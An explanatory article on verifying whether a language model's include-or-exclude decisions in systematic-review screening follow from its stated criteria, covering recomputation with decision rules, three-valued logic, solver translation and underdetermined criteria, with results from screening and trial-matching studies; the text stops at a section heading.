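# Checking Whether a Language Model's Decision Follows from Its Stated Criteria, and Sending Inconsistent Cases to Human Review

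## Include and exclude decisions made by a language model

A systematic review gathers all the research on one question and draws a joint conclusion from it. Doctors and policymakers rely on such reviews, which are slow to produce, partly because the initial search is deliberately broad. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) reviewed the literature on automating reviews. Its search returned 42,981 records, each consisting of one paper's title and abstract, and the review ended with 888 papers. Screening is the first large step in narrowing the records. Someone compares each record with written criteria and decides whether to include or exclude it, and only the included papers get a full reading. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites a human pace of about 89 seconds per record. At that pace, screening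 42,981 records would take one person more than a thousand hours.

Reviewers can now use a large language model to decide which records to include. They write the criteria into an instruction, and the model returns "include" or "exclude" for each record, often with reasons. Its decision may contradict the criteria, its own answers about them, or the reasons it gives. A program can search for these contradictions and flag the record for a person to decide. The search takes little computation, but it is hard to know what it detects, because a decision can be free of contradictions and still be wrong.

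### From criteria to a decision

The prompt usually contains the criteria and the record's title and abstract. Sandner, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, found this in most of the 14 approaches they compared, and a few also included the review's title or aim. The replies varied more. About half of the approaches asked the model for only one keyword, which leaves nothing to check the decision against.

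Other designs require much more output. The prompt in Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), *SESR-Eval*, casts the model as a software engineering researcher and requests a judgement on each criterion and on the record as a whole. The model gives each judgement as true or false, as a probability between 0 and 1, and as a rating from 1 to 7. The reply has a fixed, machine-readable layout with an overall decision and its reasoning, a list of answers on the inclusion criteria and another on the exclusion criteria. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, sent many records at once and asked for a table with one row per record. Each row holds a letter (I for include, E for exclude, F for a doubtful record that needs full-text reading) and a reason of at most one sentence, such as "Cardiac rehabilitation trial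 with no stem‐cell intervention".

A model can produce a decision, criterion-level answers (yes, no or unclear for each criterion) and a rationale, which is its written reasons for the decision. A decision rule is the formula that combines the criterion-level answers into one decision.

An invented review of online therapy for insomnia will serve as the example throughout. It requires a randomised trial (IC1), adult participants (IC2) and at least one month of follow-up (IC3), and it rules out conference abstracts (EC1) and animal studies (EC2). Its decision rule is

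(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

so that one failed inclusion criterion, or one exclusion criterion that applies, is enough to exclude a record. Now an abstract arrives that describes a randomised trial in adults and does not mention follow-up. The model answers: "exclude, follow-up too short".

Such an answer may not follow the formula. A language model writes its reply in order, choosing each piece of text based on what comes before it. Huotala and colleagues point out that the overall decision may therefore contradict the model's own answers on the criteria, for instance when the decision comes first. They separately tested a design in which a program computes the decision from the answers.

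### Why a wrong exclusion costs more

If the model includes an irrelevant record, a reviewer loses some time opening the full text and noticing the mistake, but if it excludes a relevant one, probably nobody opens the paper and the review goes ahead without it. Cochrane (2022), an organisation whose standards guide reviews in medicine, accordingly trains reviewers to ask whether a record *could* meet all the criteria and to remove only what is obviously irrelevant. Under that advice, the insomnia record stays in, because the trial may well have followed its participants for a month, and the full text will show whether it did.

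A confusion matrix counts both kinds of error by comparing the model's decisions with those of expert reviewers. The matrix below shows the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,501 records from a health review. It comes from a benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, which *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed.

| | Experts include | Experts exclude |
|---|---|---|
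| **Model includes** | 82 (true positives) | 281 (false positives) |
| **Model excludes** | 90 (false negatives) | 4,048 (true negatives) |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the model includes, here 82 of 172, or 48%. Lost evidence is the share of relevant records that it wrongly excludes, here 90 of 172, or 52%. Precision is the share of the model's inclusions that are relevant, here 82 of 363, or 23%.

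The same model's accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, was 92%, which greatly overstates how well it performed. Another model in the benchmark, Gemma 7B, excluded every record it classified and found none of the 172 relevant ones, but its accuracy was still 96% because nearly all the records were irrelevant.

Madeyski and colleagues suggest weighting the errors instead. As a plausible default, they count one missed paper as ten false positives. Llama's weighted total is then 10 × 90 + 281 = 1,181 and Gemma's is 1,720, which correctly ranks Llama ahead. The ratio is a judgement, though, and it gives odd results at the extremes. A screener that kept every record would have 4,329 false positives, so at ten to one it would rank below Gemma, which excluded every record. Keeping everything ranks higher only when a missed paper counts for more than about 25 false positives. Madeyski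 and colleagues leave the ratio to the people who will use the review, since some kinds of review tolerate missed papers better than others.

### Correctness, consistency, faithfulness and stability

"Exclude, follow-up too short" could be faulty in four respects, and each of them can fail while the other three hold.

*Correctness* means that the decision matches the one careful expert reviewers would reach. Suppose the model treats the unreported follow-up as too short, answers "no" on IC3, gives that as its reason, and excludes the record on every run. The decision is incorrect because experts would have kept the record and checked the full text. Yet it follows from the formula, which excludes any record with a "no" on IC3, and the rationale accurately describes how the model reached it. It is also the same on every run and breaks none of the criteria, since they don't specify how to treat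 unreported follow-up.

*Consistency* means that the decision agrees with the criteria, the criterion-level answers and the rationale. Suppose the model again answers "no" on IC3 but includes the record on every run because it is a randomised trial of online therapy in adults. If that reason appears in the rationale and produced the decision, the rationale is accurate. The decision is also correct, but it conflicts with the "no" on IC3. A check would therefore flag the record, and the reviewer would find that the model's answer on IC3 was wrong even though its decision was right.

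A rationale is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the decision. For a different record, a randomised trial in fifteen-year-olds with one week of follow-up, the model answers "no" on both IC2 and IC3, excludes the record on every run and writes "follow-up too short". The follow-up is too short, and the exclusion is correct. But if the participants' age alone produced the decision, and the model would have included the same trial in adults despite the single week, the rationale is wrong about the cause, and rereading the reply will not reveal this. Such rationales can result from rationalisation, which is writing reasons to fit a decision reached on other grounds.

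*Stability* means that the decision stays the same when someone repeats the run or changes irrelevant details. A first run on the insomnia record might answer "unclear" on IC3 and include the record because the follow-up needs checking. That decision would be correct, consistent and, we assume here, faithful, but a second run with the same prompt might exclude the record. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) observed this kind of instability in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, when they ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on 1,131 records from a review about the social meaning of gaze. Both runs kept between 82% and 83% of the records known to be relevant, so comparing totals would not have revealed that the runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 relevant ones that only one run kept.

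Of the four properties, consistency is the easiest to check in a large batch of records, because looking for contradictions requires only the criteria and the model's reply. Checking stability requires further runs, checking correctness requires an expert's decision on the same record, and checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model or its input. The decisions contain many errors, and how much a review gains from finding contradictions depends on how many of those errors involve one.

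### How accurate the decisions are

The broadest recent figures come from SESR-Eval, a software engineering benchmark that Huotala and colleagues built in 2025 from the published screening files of 24 reviews. They selected the 24 after checking 169 sets of research materials for usable screening data. The original reviewers included 4,197 of the benchmark's 34,528 records. The labels cover only the overall decision, so the benchmark can show that a model wrongly excluded a record but not which criterion it misjudged. None of the nine models in the first test combined high recall with reasonable precision.

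In October 2026, Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven of the original nine. Six of the newer models were too expensive to run on the full benchmark, so the comparison of all fifteen uses a 5% sample of 1,726 records. On that sample, the newer models lost an average of 59% of the evidence, compared with 49% for the older ones. Weighting each review equally gives averages of 52% and 42%.

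The newer models were stricter than the older ones but performed about as well overall. Their precision averaged 0.64, against 0.58 for the older models, so a larger share of what they kept was relevant. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 36% of the evidence at a precision of 0.51, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 62% at 0.75. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, is near 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.365 for the newer models and 0.347 for the older ones when averaged over reviews, and 0.412 and 0.433 when pooled over records. Greater strictness is still a problem in screening, where losing relevant records is a more serious error than keeping irrelevant ones.

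The share of evidence lost varied far more between reviews than between models. When seven older and two newer models screened the full benchmark, the loss ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, while the models' averages across reviews ranged from 34% to 62%. A team that picks a model by its average score therefore knows little about how well it will do on the team's own question.

Several things limit these results. Six of the eight newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and Huotala and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound. The prompts contained no worked examples, although such examples had helped in earlier tests. Some of the original reviewers' labels are probably wrong, but Huotala and colleagues doubt that these errors could explain losses this large.

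Studies in medicine usually report higher recall. Fagerberg and colleagues tested four models on a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack, with 93 relevant records among 790, and measured recall between 95% and 100% at 100 records per prompt. That was a single review, and the models may have seen its published conclusions in training. Two reviewers also rechecked the records where one of the two strongest models contradicted the human label in all ten runs, and changed five from "include" to "exclude". A model that missed only those five would have had 95% recall under the original labels instead of 100%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five health reviews, on which two models reached 90% to 100% recall and a third reached 77% to 89%. Sandner and colleagues collected older studies, which mostly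 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six approaches in those studies passed 95% recall, but none consistently reached the 99% that Cochrane asks of a tool that replaces human screening.

High recall often comes with many irrelevant records. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tried 515 prompts on four medical reviews and obtained an average recall of 84% with a precision of 18.5%. Recall rose when the prompt contained less information about the review. Similarly, the approach with the highest recall in Sandner and colleagues' collection gave the model the review's title but no criteria, though it also tuned its cut-off on similar reviews. They suspect that models read criteria too strictly. Criteria still help on balance. In a test of 22 models, Zabaleta and Lin found that explicitly asking about inclusion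 and exclusion criteria led to a 28.8% improvement in a combined score of recall and precision that gives recall more weight.

A screener that keeps every relevant record in a test set can still exclude relevant records elsewhere. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models into a screener that did this well on their test set, at a precision of 0.275, and then applied it to the rest of their 42,981 records. When they reread 500 of the 36,816 records it had excluded, they found two relevant ones. At that rate, nearly 150 relevant records would have been wrongly excluded, compared with the 1,819 records that passed this stage. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could be far lower or higher.

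Human screeners also miss relevant records. In the gaze review, Figalová and colleagues had the lead reviewer and a team of four trained assistants each screen the same records as GPT-5.4. Each kept about 82% to 83% of the records known to be relevant, about the same share as the model, and the two agreed on 72.8% of all records.

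## Recomputing the decision from answers to each criterion

The most direct way to look for a contradiction is to work out the decision a second time. The model answers each criterion, ordinary code applies the decision rule to the answers, and the program compares the result with the model's own decision. For the insomnia review, the check takes only a few lines:

```
answers  = the model's yes, no or unclear on IC1, IC2, IC3, EC1, EC2
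decision = the model's own "include" or "exclude"

result = (IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

if result is "no":   expected = "exclude"
otherwise:           expected = "include"    # result is "yes" or "unclear"

if decision differs from expected:   flag the record
```

If the recomputed decision differs from the model's decision, then the model's decision, one of its answers or the formula is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, so a person has to review the case. A match doesn't prove that the decision is right, because a wrong answer can lead the formula and the model to the same wrong decision.

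Reviewers write the formula once, before screening starts. Most formulas follow this pattern, including those used to match patients to clinical trials. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) defines a patient as ineligible if any exclusion criterion applies, irrelevant if only an inclusion criterion fails, and eligible otherwise. The order of these rules doesn't affect who gets into the trial, only the label for a patient who meets an exclusion criterion and also fails an inclusion criterion.

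The program also has to account for the type of criterion, because a yes on IC1 counts in a record's favour and a yes on EC1 counts against it. A model can easily get this backwards. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) uses the label "met" for both types, so it has to specify that "met" on an exclusion criterion means the disqualifying condition holds. Separate labels may be safer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares its trial-matching system, VERDICT, with language models that judge patients directly. In preparing one of these comparisons, the researchers found that GPT-4.1 did better with "included/not included" for inclusion criteria and "excluded/not excluded" for exclusion criteria than with "met/not met" for both.

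### Yes, no and unclear

Abstracts leave out many of the facts needed to apply the criteria. If the model can answer only yes or no, it has to choose one even when the fact is missing. Three-valued logic adds "unclear" and extends AND, OR and NOT to cover it. The table below uses the logician Stephen Kleene's version. The result is "yes" or "no" when the known answers settle it, and "unclear" when it depends on the missing ones.

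| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | unclear | unclear | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no |
| unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| unclear | no | no | unclear | unclear |
| no | no | no | no | yes |

For the insomnia record, which does not mention follow-up, suppose the model answers "yes" on IC1 and IC2, "unclear" on IC3, and "no" on both exclusion criteria. The calculation is then:

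- IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3 = yes AND yes AND unclear = unclear
- NOT (EC1 OR EC2) = NOT (no OR no) = yes
- unclear AND yes = unclear

The formula leaves the record undetermined. Undetermined records are kept at the abstract stage, so the model's exclusion fails the check. A record can still be excluded when one answer is unclear. If the participants were fifteen years old, IC2 would be "no", and the result would be "no" however long the follow-up was.

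The check catches the wrong exclusion only because the model answered "unclear". If it had answered "no" on IC3, the formula would also have excluded the record. The instructions therefore need to define "unclear" carefully. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* defines its equivalent label, "insufficient", as a description of the evidence, not of the model's confidence. If an abstract does not report the follow-up, "unclear" is the right answer even when the model is certain that the information is missing.

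Models do not make this distinction reliably. In one of the VERDICT comparisons, GPT-4.1 judged a ten-year-old boy with signs of sleep apnoea against a trial that excluded patients with unstable health conditions. His record mentioned no such conditions. The model answered "not excluded" under one prompt and "not enough information" under another, with almost the same reason each time. The difference hardly matters for an exclusion criterion at the abstract stage, because both "no" and "unclear" keep the record in. It does matter for an inclusion criterion such as IC3, where "no" excludes the record and "unclear" keeps it.

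### One request or several

If a model gives its decision before its answers in the same reply, it may contradict the decision once it works through the criteria. It may also choose answers that fit the decision, because the decision is already part of the text it is continuing. The reply is then consistent, and the check doesn't flag it. A model that reasons before replying may have already considered the criteria, but its reply may not follow that reasoning.

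If the model answers each criterion first, it can use those answers when it decides. Of the six prompts VERDICT tested on GPT-4.1, the one that scored best asked the model to assess each criterion and then give a verdict. Even so, the model can ignore what it has just written. Under this prompt, it noted that the boy had the right symptoms and that his record left most of the other criteria open. It then rejected him because of his age, which none of the trial's listed criteria mentions. It also treated the exclusion of pregnant patients as a reason to reject him, since pregnancy "is not applicable" to a boy. A formula applied to the model's answers would have ignored his age, but its result would still have included the mistake about pregnancy.

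A team can also send a separate request for each criterion. Beattie, Neufeld and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching*, did this for thirteen criteria, searching each patient's file for the passages relevant to each one. On 40 patients, 87% of GPT-4's answers were correct, but its accuracy ranged from 100% on whether the patient spoke English to 65% on whether the patient had had a heart attack in the past six months. The model often recognised the heart attack but got the dates wrong. A team that scores each criterion separately can see which answers to distrust, which it couldn't tell from a single overall score.

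Separate requests also keep one answer from influencing the next. They cost more because the model has to read the same abstract once per criterion. The 24 reviews in the SESR-Eval benchmark have 203 criteria in total, so the number of requests would grow more than eightfold. The overall decision then needs its own request, and some mismatches will arise only because the model judged the same record differently each time. Huotala and colleagues plan to try several small models, each assessing one criterion, which might reduce the cost.

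### Disagreements in six software engineering reviews

How many errors this check could catch depends on where screening goes wrong. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined screening errors one at a time in six software engineering reviews with 1,044 papers in total. People and at least two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, screened the titles and abstracts. The models returned a decision and a brief rationale. Several researchers agreed on the reference decisions in four reviews, and a single researcher made them in the other two. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between people and models ranged from 0.52 to 0.77.

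The researchers then sorted the disagreements by cause and arrived at seven patterns. The counts below add up the figures for the six reviews.

| Pattern | Example | Relevant papers lost | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic inferred | A paper on testing AI passes as one on using AI for testing | 14 | 22 |
| Topic present but not the main focus | Time pressure appears only as a motivation | 5 | 18 |
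| Scope of a term | A model places Volvo Trucks outside the software industry | 12 | 7 |
| Information missing from the abstract | A paper on effort estimation does not mention expert judgement | 10 | 3 |
| Too much weight on keywords | A diabetes study mentions open-source software | 0 | 8 |
| Human error | Two people overlook a paper about time pressure | 4 | 1 |
| Criteria combined wrongly | A model requires two criteria where one is enough | 4 | 0 |
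| **Total** | | **49** | **59** |

Mäntylä and colleagues give slightly lower totals in their text for two patterns, 32 instead of 36 for wrong topics and 18 instead of 19 for the scope of a term. The row for human error covers people's mistakes that the models' output revealed, although the one irrelevant paper in that row was a borderline case.

In a review of time pressure in software engineering, models sometimes combined the inclusion criteria wrongly. A paper had to meet only one of the two criteria, but the models excluded some papers for failing the other, because they tend to read a list of criteria as joined by AND. The researchers reran the review with a separate judgement on each criterion and combined the judgements in code, which recovered four relevant papers that the models had wrongly excluded. This worked only because the researchers had noticed the problem and used OR in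 the code. If they had used AND, the code would have repeated the models' mistake.

The same review excluded a paper if "The task studied is not a software development task". Gemini was right more often than wrong, but it repeatedly wrote a correct rationale about the task and then made the wrong decision, probably because of the "not". GPT-4.1 mini did not have this problem. Recomputation catches the error if Gemini answers "no" on this criterion, meaning that the exclusion does not apply, but excludes the paper anyway. If the negation leads Gemini to answer "yes" instead, the formula also excludes the paper, and recomputation misses the error.

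These negation errors belong to the wrong-topic pattern, which accounts for four lost papers in the time pressure review. By these counts, negation errors and wrongly combined criteria explain at most eight of the 108 disagreements. Most of the rest are about what a term covers or what a paper is about. For example, a model that places Volvo Trucks outside the software industry will answer "no" on that criterion and exclude the paper, as the formula requires.

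Mäntylä and colleagues also found overall decisions that did not match the model's own answers on the criteria, though they do not report how often this happened. They recommend asking about each criterion in a separate request and combining the answers with ordinary code. They add that nobody has yet measured how much their recommendations help.

### How often the decision contradicts the answers

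VERDICT measured something close to a contradiction rate. It gave GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, two models from 2025, the conditions of each trial and a value for each condition. When a patient's record lacked the information, a written policy had already supplied the value if it covered the case. The models had little to do except combine the values, but their decisions differed from the required one in 19% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

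GPT-5 departed from the required decision about as often as the smaller GPT-5 mini, in 29% of cases compared with 28% under one prompt, and 19% compared with 20% under the other. Explaining the policy in the prompt did not replace working out the values. Models given only the patient's record and the trial's criteria departed from the required decision in 30% to 37% of cases, and models also given the policy did so in 32% to 35%.

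These rates may not carry over to the screening of papers. The values were supplied to the models, so a model may have overruled a value that differed from the answer it would have given, and it might follow its own answers more closely. Huotala and colleagues have the data to measure this directly, since the replies in their main experiment contain an overall decision and an answer on every criterion, from nine models on 34,528 records. They used these replies to compare the models, but did not compare each decision with the answers in the same reply.

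### Letting the formula decide

If code can compute the decision, a team might stop asking the model for one. Huotala and colleagues tested this with their eight newer models on the sample of 1,726 records, about 360 of them relevant. The models judged only the individual criteria, and a program applied each review's formula to their answers. The table compares the averages with those from the earlier run, in which the models also made the overall decision.

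| Average of eight models | Model decides | Formula decides |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Relevant papers lost | 212 | 222 |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in lost papers is 4 to 16. The effect varied between models. GPT-5.5 lost 19 more papers, while Kimi K2.6 lost four fewer. Huotala and colleagues conclude that the formula made screening stricter without making it more precise, and they advise against using it this way.

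However, the experiment changed the prompt and reply format as well as the way of reaching the decision. The new prompt gave fuller instructions on how to interpret the criteria. The new reply format separated inclusion from exclusion criteria and explained that a probability meant the probability that the criterion was met. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop. The format also asked for true or false and a probability, with no "unclear" option, so the models had to choose true or false even when the abstract lacked the relevant fact. The result therefore provides little evidence about a formula that keeps undetermined records. It also doesn't count against using the formula as a check, because a mismatch would then send the paper to a person and the formula could not exclude anything by itself.

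There are two plausible explanations for the extra losses. One is that a single wrong answer on any criterion excludes a relevant record. If a model answers each of eight criteria correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will keep only 66% of the relevant records. To keep 95% of them, it would need to answer each criterion correctly 99.4% of the time. Real accuracy can be much lower. With the figures that Beattie and colleagues measured, and again assuming independent errors, GPT-4 would answer all thirteen criteria correctly for only about 15% of patients.

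The other explanation is that the overall decision contains useful judgement which the formula discards. Huotala and colleagues point out that a model deciding for itself can give some criteria more weight than others. This can be sensible because written criteria are often stricter than practice. According to *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025), requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who might still be eligible under fewer, more practical conditions. The review cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which giving more weight to the important criteria led to better matches. Some systems for screening papers also avoid a strict formula. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines the answers into a score and ranks the records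 by it.

Trial matching offers some evidence on both explanations. TrialGPT (Jin and colleagues, 2024) labels each criterion separately but does not produce a yes-or-no decision on the patient. The VERDICT researchers tried four ways of combining its labels. The best rule on their development data accepted a patient unless an inclusion criterion clearly failed or an exclusion criterion clearly applied, so missing information counted in the patient's favour. It did better than a majority vote, a score with a cut-off, and a rule that required a definite "included" on every inclusion criterion. Some of the harm that strict formulas do may therefore come from how they treat missing facts, and three-valued logic can repair that without any holistic judgement.

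On the 552 patient–trial pairs of the main test, the permissive rule found 71% of the eligible pairs using GPT-4o's labels, compared with 65% when GPT-4o judged each patient as a whole. Using GPT-4.1's labels, the rule found only 23%, while GPT-4.1's overall judgement found 92%. The two methods used different prompts, and most of the reference labels came from a panel of GPT-5 judges, of which a clinician checked only a sample. Still, the same rule produced very different results with different labels. When the rule and the model's decision disagree, a reviewer therefore has no general reason to trust one over the other. At the abstract stage, the cautious choice is to keep the record until someone has looked at it.

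### Translating criteria for a solver

Clinical trials often have criteria with numerical thresholds, time limits and nested conditions. Some systems translate these criteria into a formal language and pass them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a trial requires patients to be at least 18 and a patient is 52. The language model translates this into "age = 52" and "age ≥ 18", the solver finds no conflict, and the patient counts as eligible. If the statements contradicted each other, the patient would be ineligible.

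A solver leaves missing facts open, so a patient passes if some possible value would make them eligible. This is similar to using the three-valued formula and keeping undetermined records, but a solver can also detect links between missing facts. Suppose a trial requires a body mass index of at least 30 and excludes anyone heavier than 100 kg, and a patient's record gives a height of 1.90 m but no weight. The truth table returns "unclear" for both criteria and for the patient. A solver given the formula for body mass index can calculate that someone this tall must weigh more than 108 kg to reach 30, so no possible weight satisfies both criteria.

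The solver's logic is reliable, but it depends on a language model's translation. The model might use "prior chemotherapy" when translating the criteria and "chemotherapy history" when translating the patient's record. The solver then treats the two as unrelated, finds no contradiction and accepts the patient. Qu and colleagues warn that such mismatches cause too many patients to be counted as eligible. They added a step in which the language model first writes down facts that the record implies. For example, if a patient walks independently and does the shopping, the model infers a low score on a disability scale, and the solver can then reject the patient for a trial that requires a high one.

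They tested the method with three open models on patient–trial pairs from three years of a public benchmark. When the models judged eligibility directly, their accuracy averaged 62.5%. It rose to 65.6% when the models wrote out a partly symbolic version of the problem before judging eligibility themselves, and to about 72% when a solver did the logical reasoning instead. The inferred facts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

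The solver was also stricter. On the 2023 data, direct judgement found 91% of the eligible patients but correctly rejected only 25% of the ineligible ones, while the solver with inferred facts reached 76% on both. In Qu and colleagues' example of 1,000 patients, 50 of them eligible, direct judgement would send 762 to a person for review, compared with 268 for the solver. On their figures, the number of eligible patients missed rises from about 4 to about 12, which they describe as a slight increase. If one missed patient counts as much as ten false positives, the weighting Madeyski and colleagues suggest for papers, the solver still has the lower weighted error. This holds until one missed patient counts for more than about 62 false positives. On the 2021 and 2022 data, though, the solver found only 56% and 57% of the eligible patients, compared with 87% and 89% for direct judgement.

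VERDICT provides figures on the translation errors themselves. With GPT-5 mini as its language model, it disagreed with the official label on 59 of 363 patient–trial pairs. The researchers traced every case to its cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT handled missing information differently from the labels | 31 |
| The labels reflected broad relevance more than strict eligibility | 14 |
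| The language model translated the text wrongly | 10 |
| A criterion could not be judged from the patient's record | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

Translation errors thus caused wrong decisions in 2.8% of the pairs. The translations contained more errors than this, because the count excludes those that did not change the decision. In a separate audit, 99.6% of the individual conditions kept their meaning, but only 94.3% of the criteria were fully correct. If errors were evenly distributed, more than a third of trials with eight criteria would have at least one mistranslated criterion. Missing information was still the larger problem, and a solver cannot resolve it unless people choose a policy for handling it.

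A solver does not guarantee better decisions either. On the same pairs, another solver-based system scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, which was lower than the 0.78 GPT-5 mini scored by judging patients directly. VERDICT scored 0.83, and the researchers attribute its lead to the way it explicitly handles missing evidence and assumptions.

Some criteria are hard to translate into formal constraints. *SatIR* (2026), an earlier system on which VERDICT builds, uses formal constraints to search for suitable trials but leaves the final match to a language model that reads the original text. The paper reports that nuanced clinical judgements and loosely defined patient groups were hard to formalise completely. The same difficulty arises with criteria for papers. A program can store "the paper is mainly about time pressure" as a yes-or-no condition, but the language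 model still has to decide what "mainly" means.

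## When the criteria do not settle the decision

Suppose the insomnia review receives a trial of a six-week online course in which the researchers last questioned participants two weeks after the course ended. IC3 requires at least one month of follow-up but does not specify whether to count from the first session or the last. Counting from the first gives eight weeks, which meets the requirement, while counting from the last gives two weeks, which does not. Both "include" and "exclude" are therefore consistent with IC3.

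Such a case is *underdetermined*, meaning that the criteria as written do not settle it. Recomputing the decision will not detect this, because a model that answers "yes" on IC3 and includes the record is consistent, and so is one that answers "no" and excludes it. Comparing the model's decision with an expert's can also mislead, because the expert had to choose a reading too, and a model that applied the other reading is counted as wrong.

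The problem may be common wherever people apply written rules. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied more than 193,000 decisions by a model on whether to remove or approve posts on Reddit, where both of them work. A second model checked whether each decision followed from the written rules without any added premise. In a sample of ordinary traffic, it marked 18.3% of the decisions as ones where the rules also allowed the opposite outcome. In another sample, weighted towards contested posts, the first model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The checking model classed the first model's decision as indefensible in only 19.4% of these cases. In the others, the rules allowed both outcomes or the moderators had applied an unwritten norm. These figures are estimates, since a small language model did the checking.

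### Unclear terms, competing criteria and missing facts

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways a term can be unclear, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, like "one month of follow-up" above. A vague term has one meaning but no exact boundary. "Adult participants" is vague when a trial enrolled people aged 16 to 25, because the criterion does not specify how many teenagers a trial in adults may include. When a term has several legitimate readings, language models often choose one and return it as the answer. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts".

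Uncertainty about what a term covers was a frequent cause of error in the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues examined. Huotala and colleagues measured how far nine models agreed with one another on each criterion in their 24 reviews, using Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is near 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Criteria about the language of the paper generally scored between 0.91 and 1. A criterion that excluded papers for mentioning a topic only in the introduction, when they "do not fully or partly focus on it", scored 0.26. But a criterion asking whether a topic "plays an important part of the study" scored 0.88, though it looks just as vague. Agreement depends on the papers as well as the wording, because a vague criterion causes little disagreement if few papers are borderline.

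Criteria can also conflict. Suppose the insomnia protocol excludes conference abstracts but accepts unpublished trials, and a trial was presented only at a conference. Both rules are clear, but the protocol does not rank them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar pattern when two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second its exceptions.

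The last reason the criteria may not settle a decision is that the record is missing a fact, in which case the value in three-valued logic is "unclear". The criterion itself may be precise, and the full text will probably settle the decision.

### Testing whether the criteria support a verdict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for competing criteria. A language model compares two answers to the same question using a list of criteria and names the better one. In the paper's example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is quicker over a long distance. Answer B gives one short recommendation. Each answer scores 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it doesn't.

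| Criterion | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Says what the trip costs | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Settles on a single option | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Weighted total, A against B** | **0.70 to 0.30** | **0.30 to 0.70** | | | |

The criteria have no stated weights, and the example permits both of these weightings and any between them. A wins by 0.40 under the first and loses by 0.40 under the second, although nobody disputes the scores in the table.

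The general test starts from the set of permitted weightings, *W*. A weighting gives each criterion a weight of zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and whoever wrote the criteria can narrow the set further, for instance by requiring that accuracy count for at least as much as style. For each criterion *k*, let *x*ₖ be A's score minus B's. Under a weighting *w*, A's lead over B is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

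and over all of *W* this lead, the utility difference, ranges from a smallest to a largest value. A verdict for A has support only if the smallest value is above zero, so that A wins under every permitted weighting. A verdict for B has support only if the largest value is below zero. In all other cases the judge should withhold a verdict. For the campus answers the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict has support.

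Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge names a winner anyway, without stating the extra premise the verdict needs. The term describes the output, not what happened inside the model. The alternative is to state the premise openly. For example, the person who wrote the criteria might add that naming two options and mentioning cost must each weigh at least 0.30. The other two criteria then share at most 0.40, so A wins by at least 0.20. Readers can see that the verdict depends on this addition and can object to it.

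If nobody has declared weights for the criteria, the judge can apply a stricter rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion, the judge defers.

### How often models decide anyway

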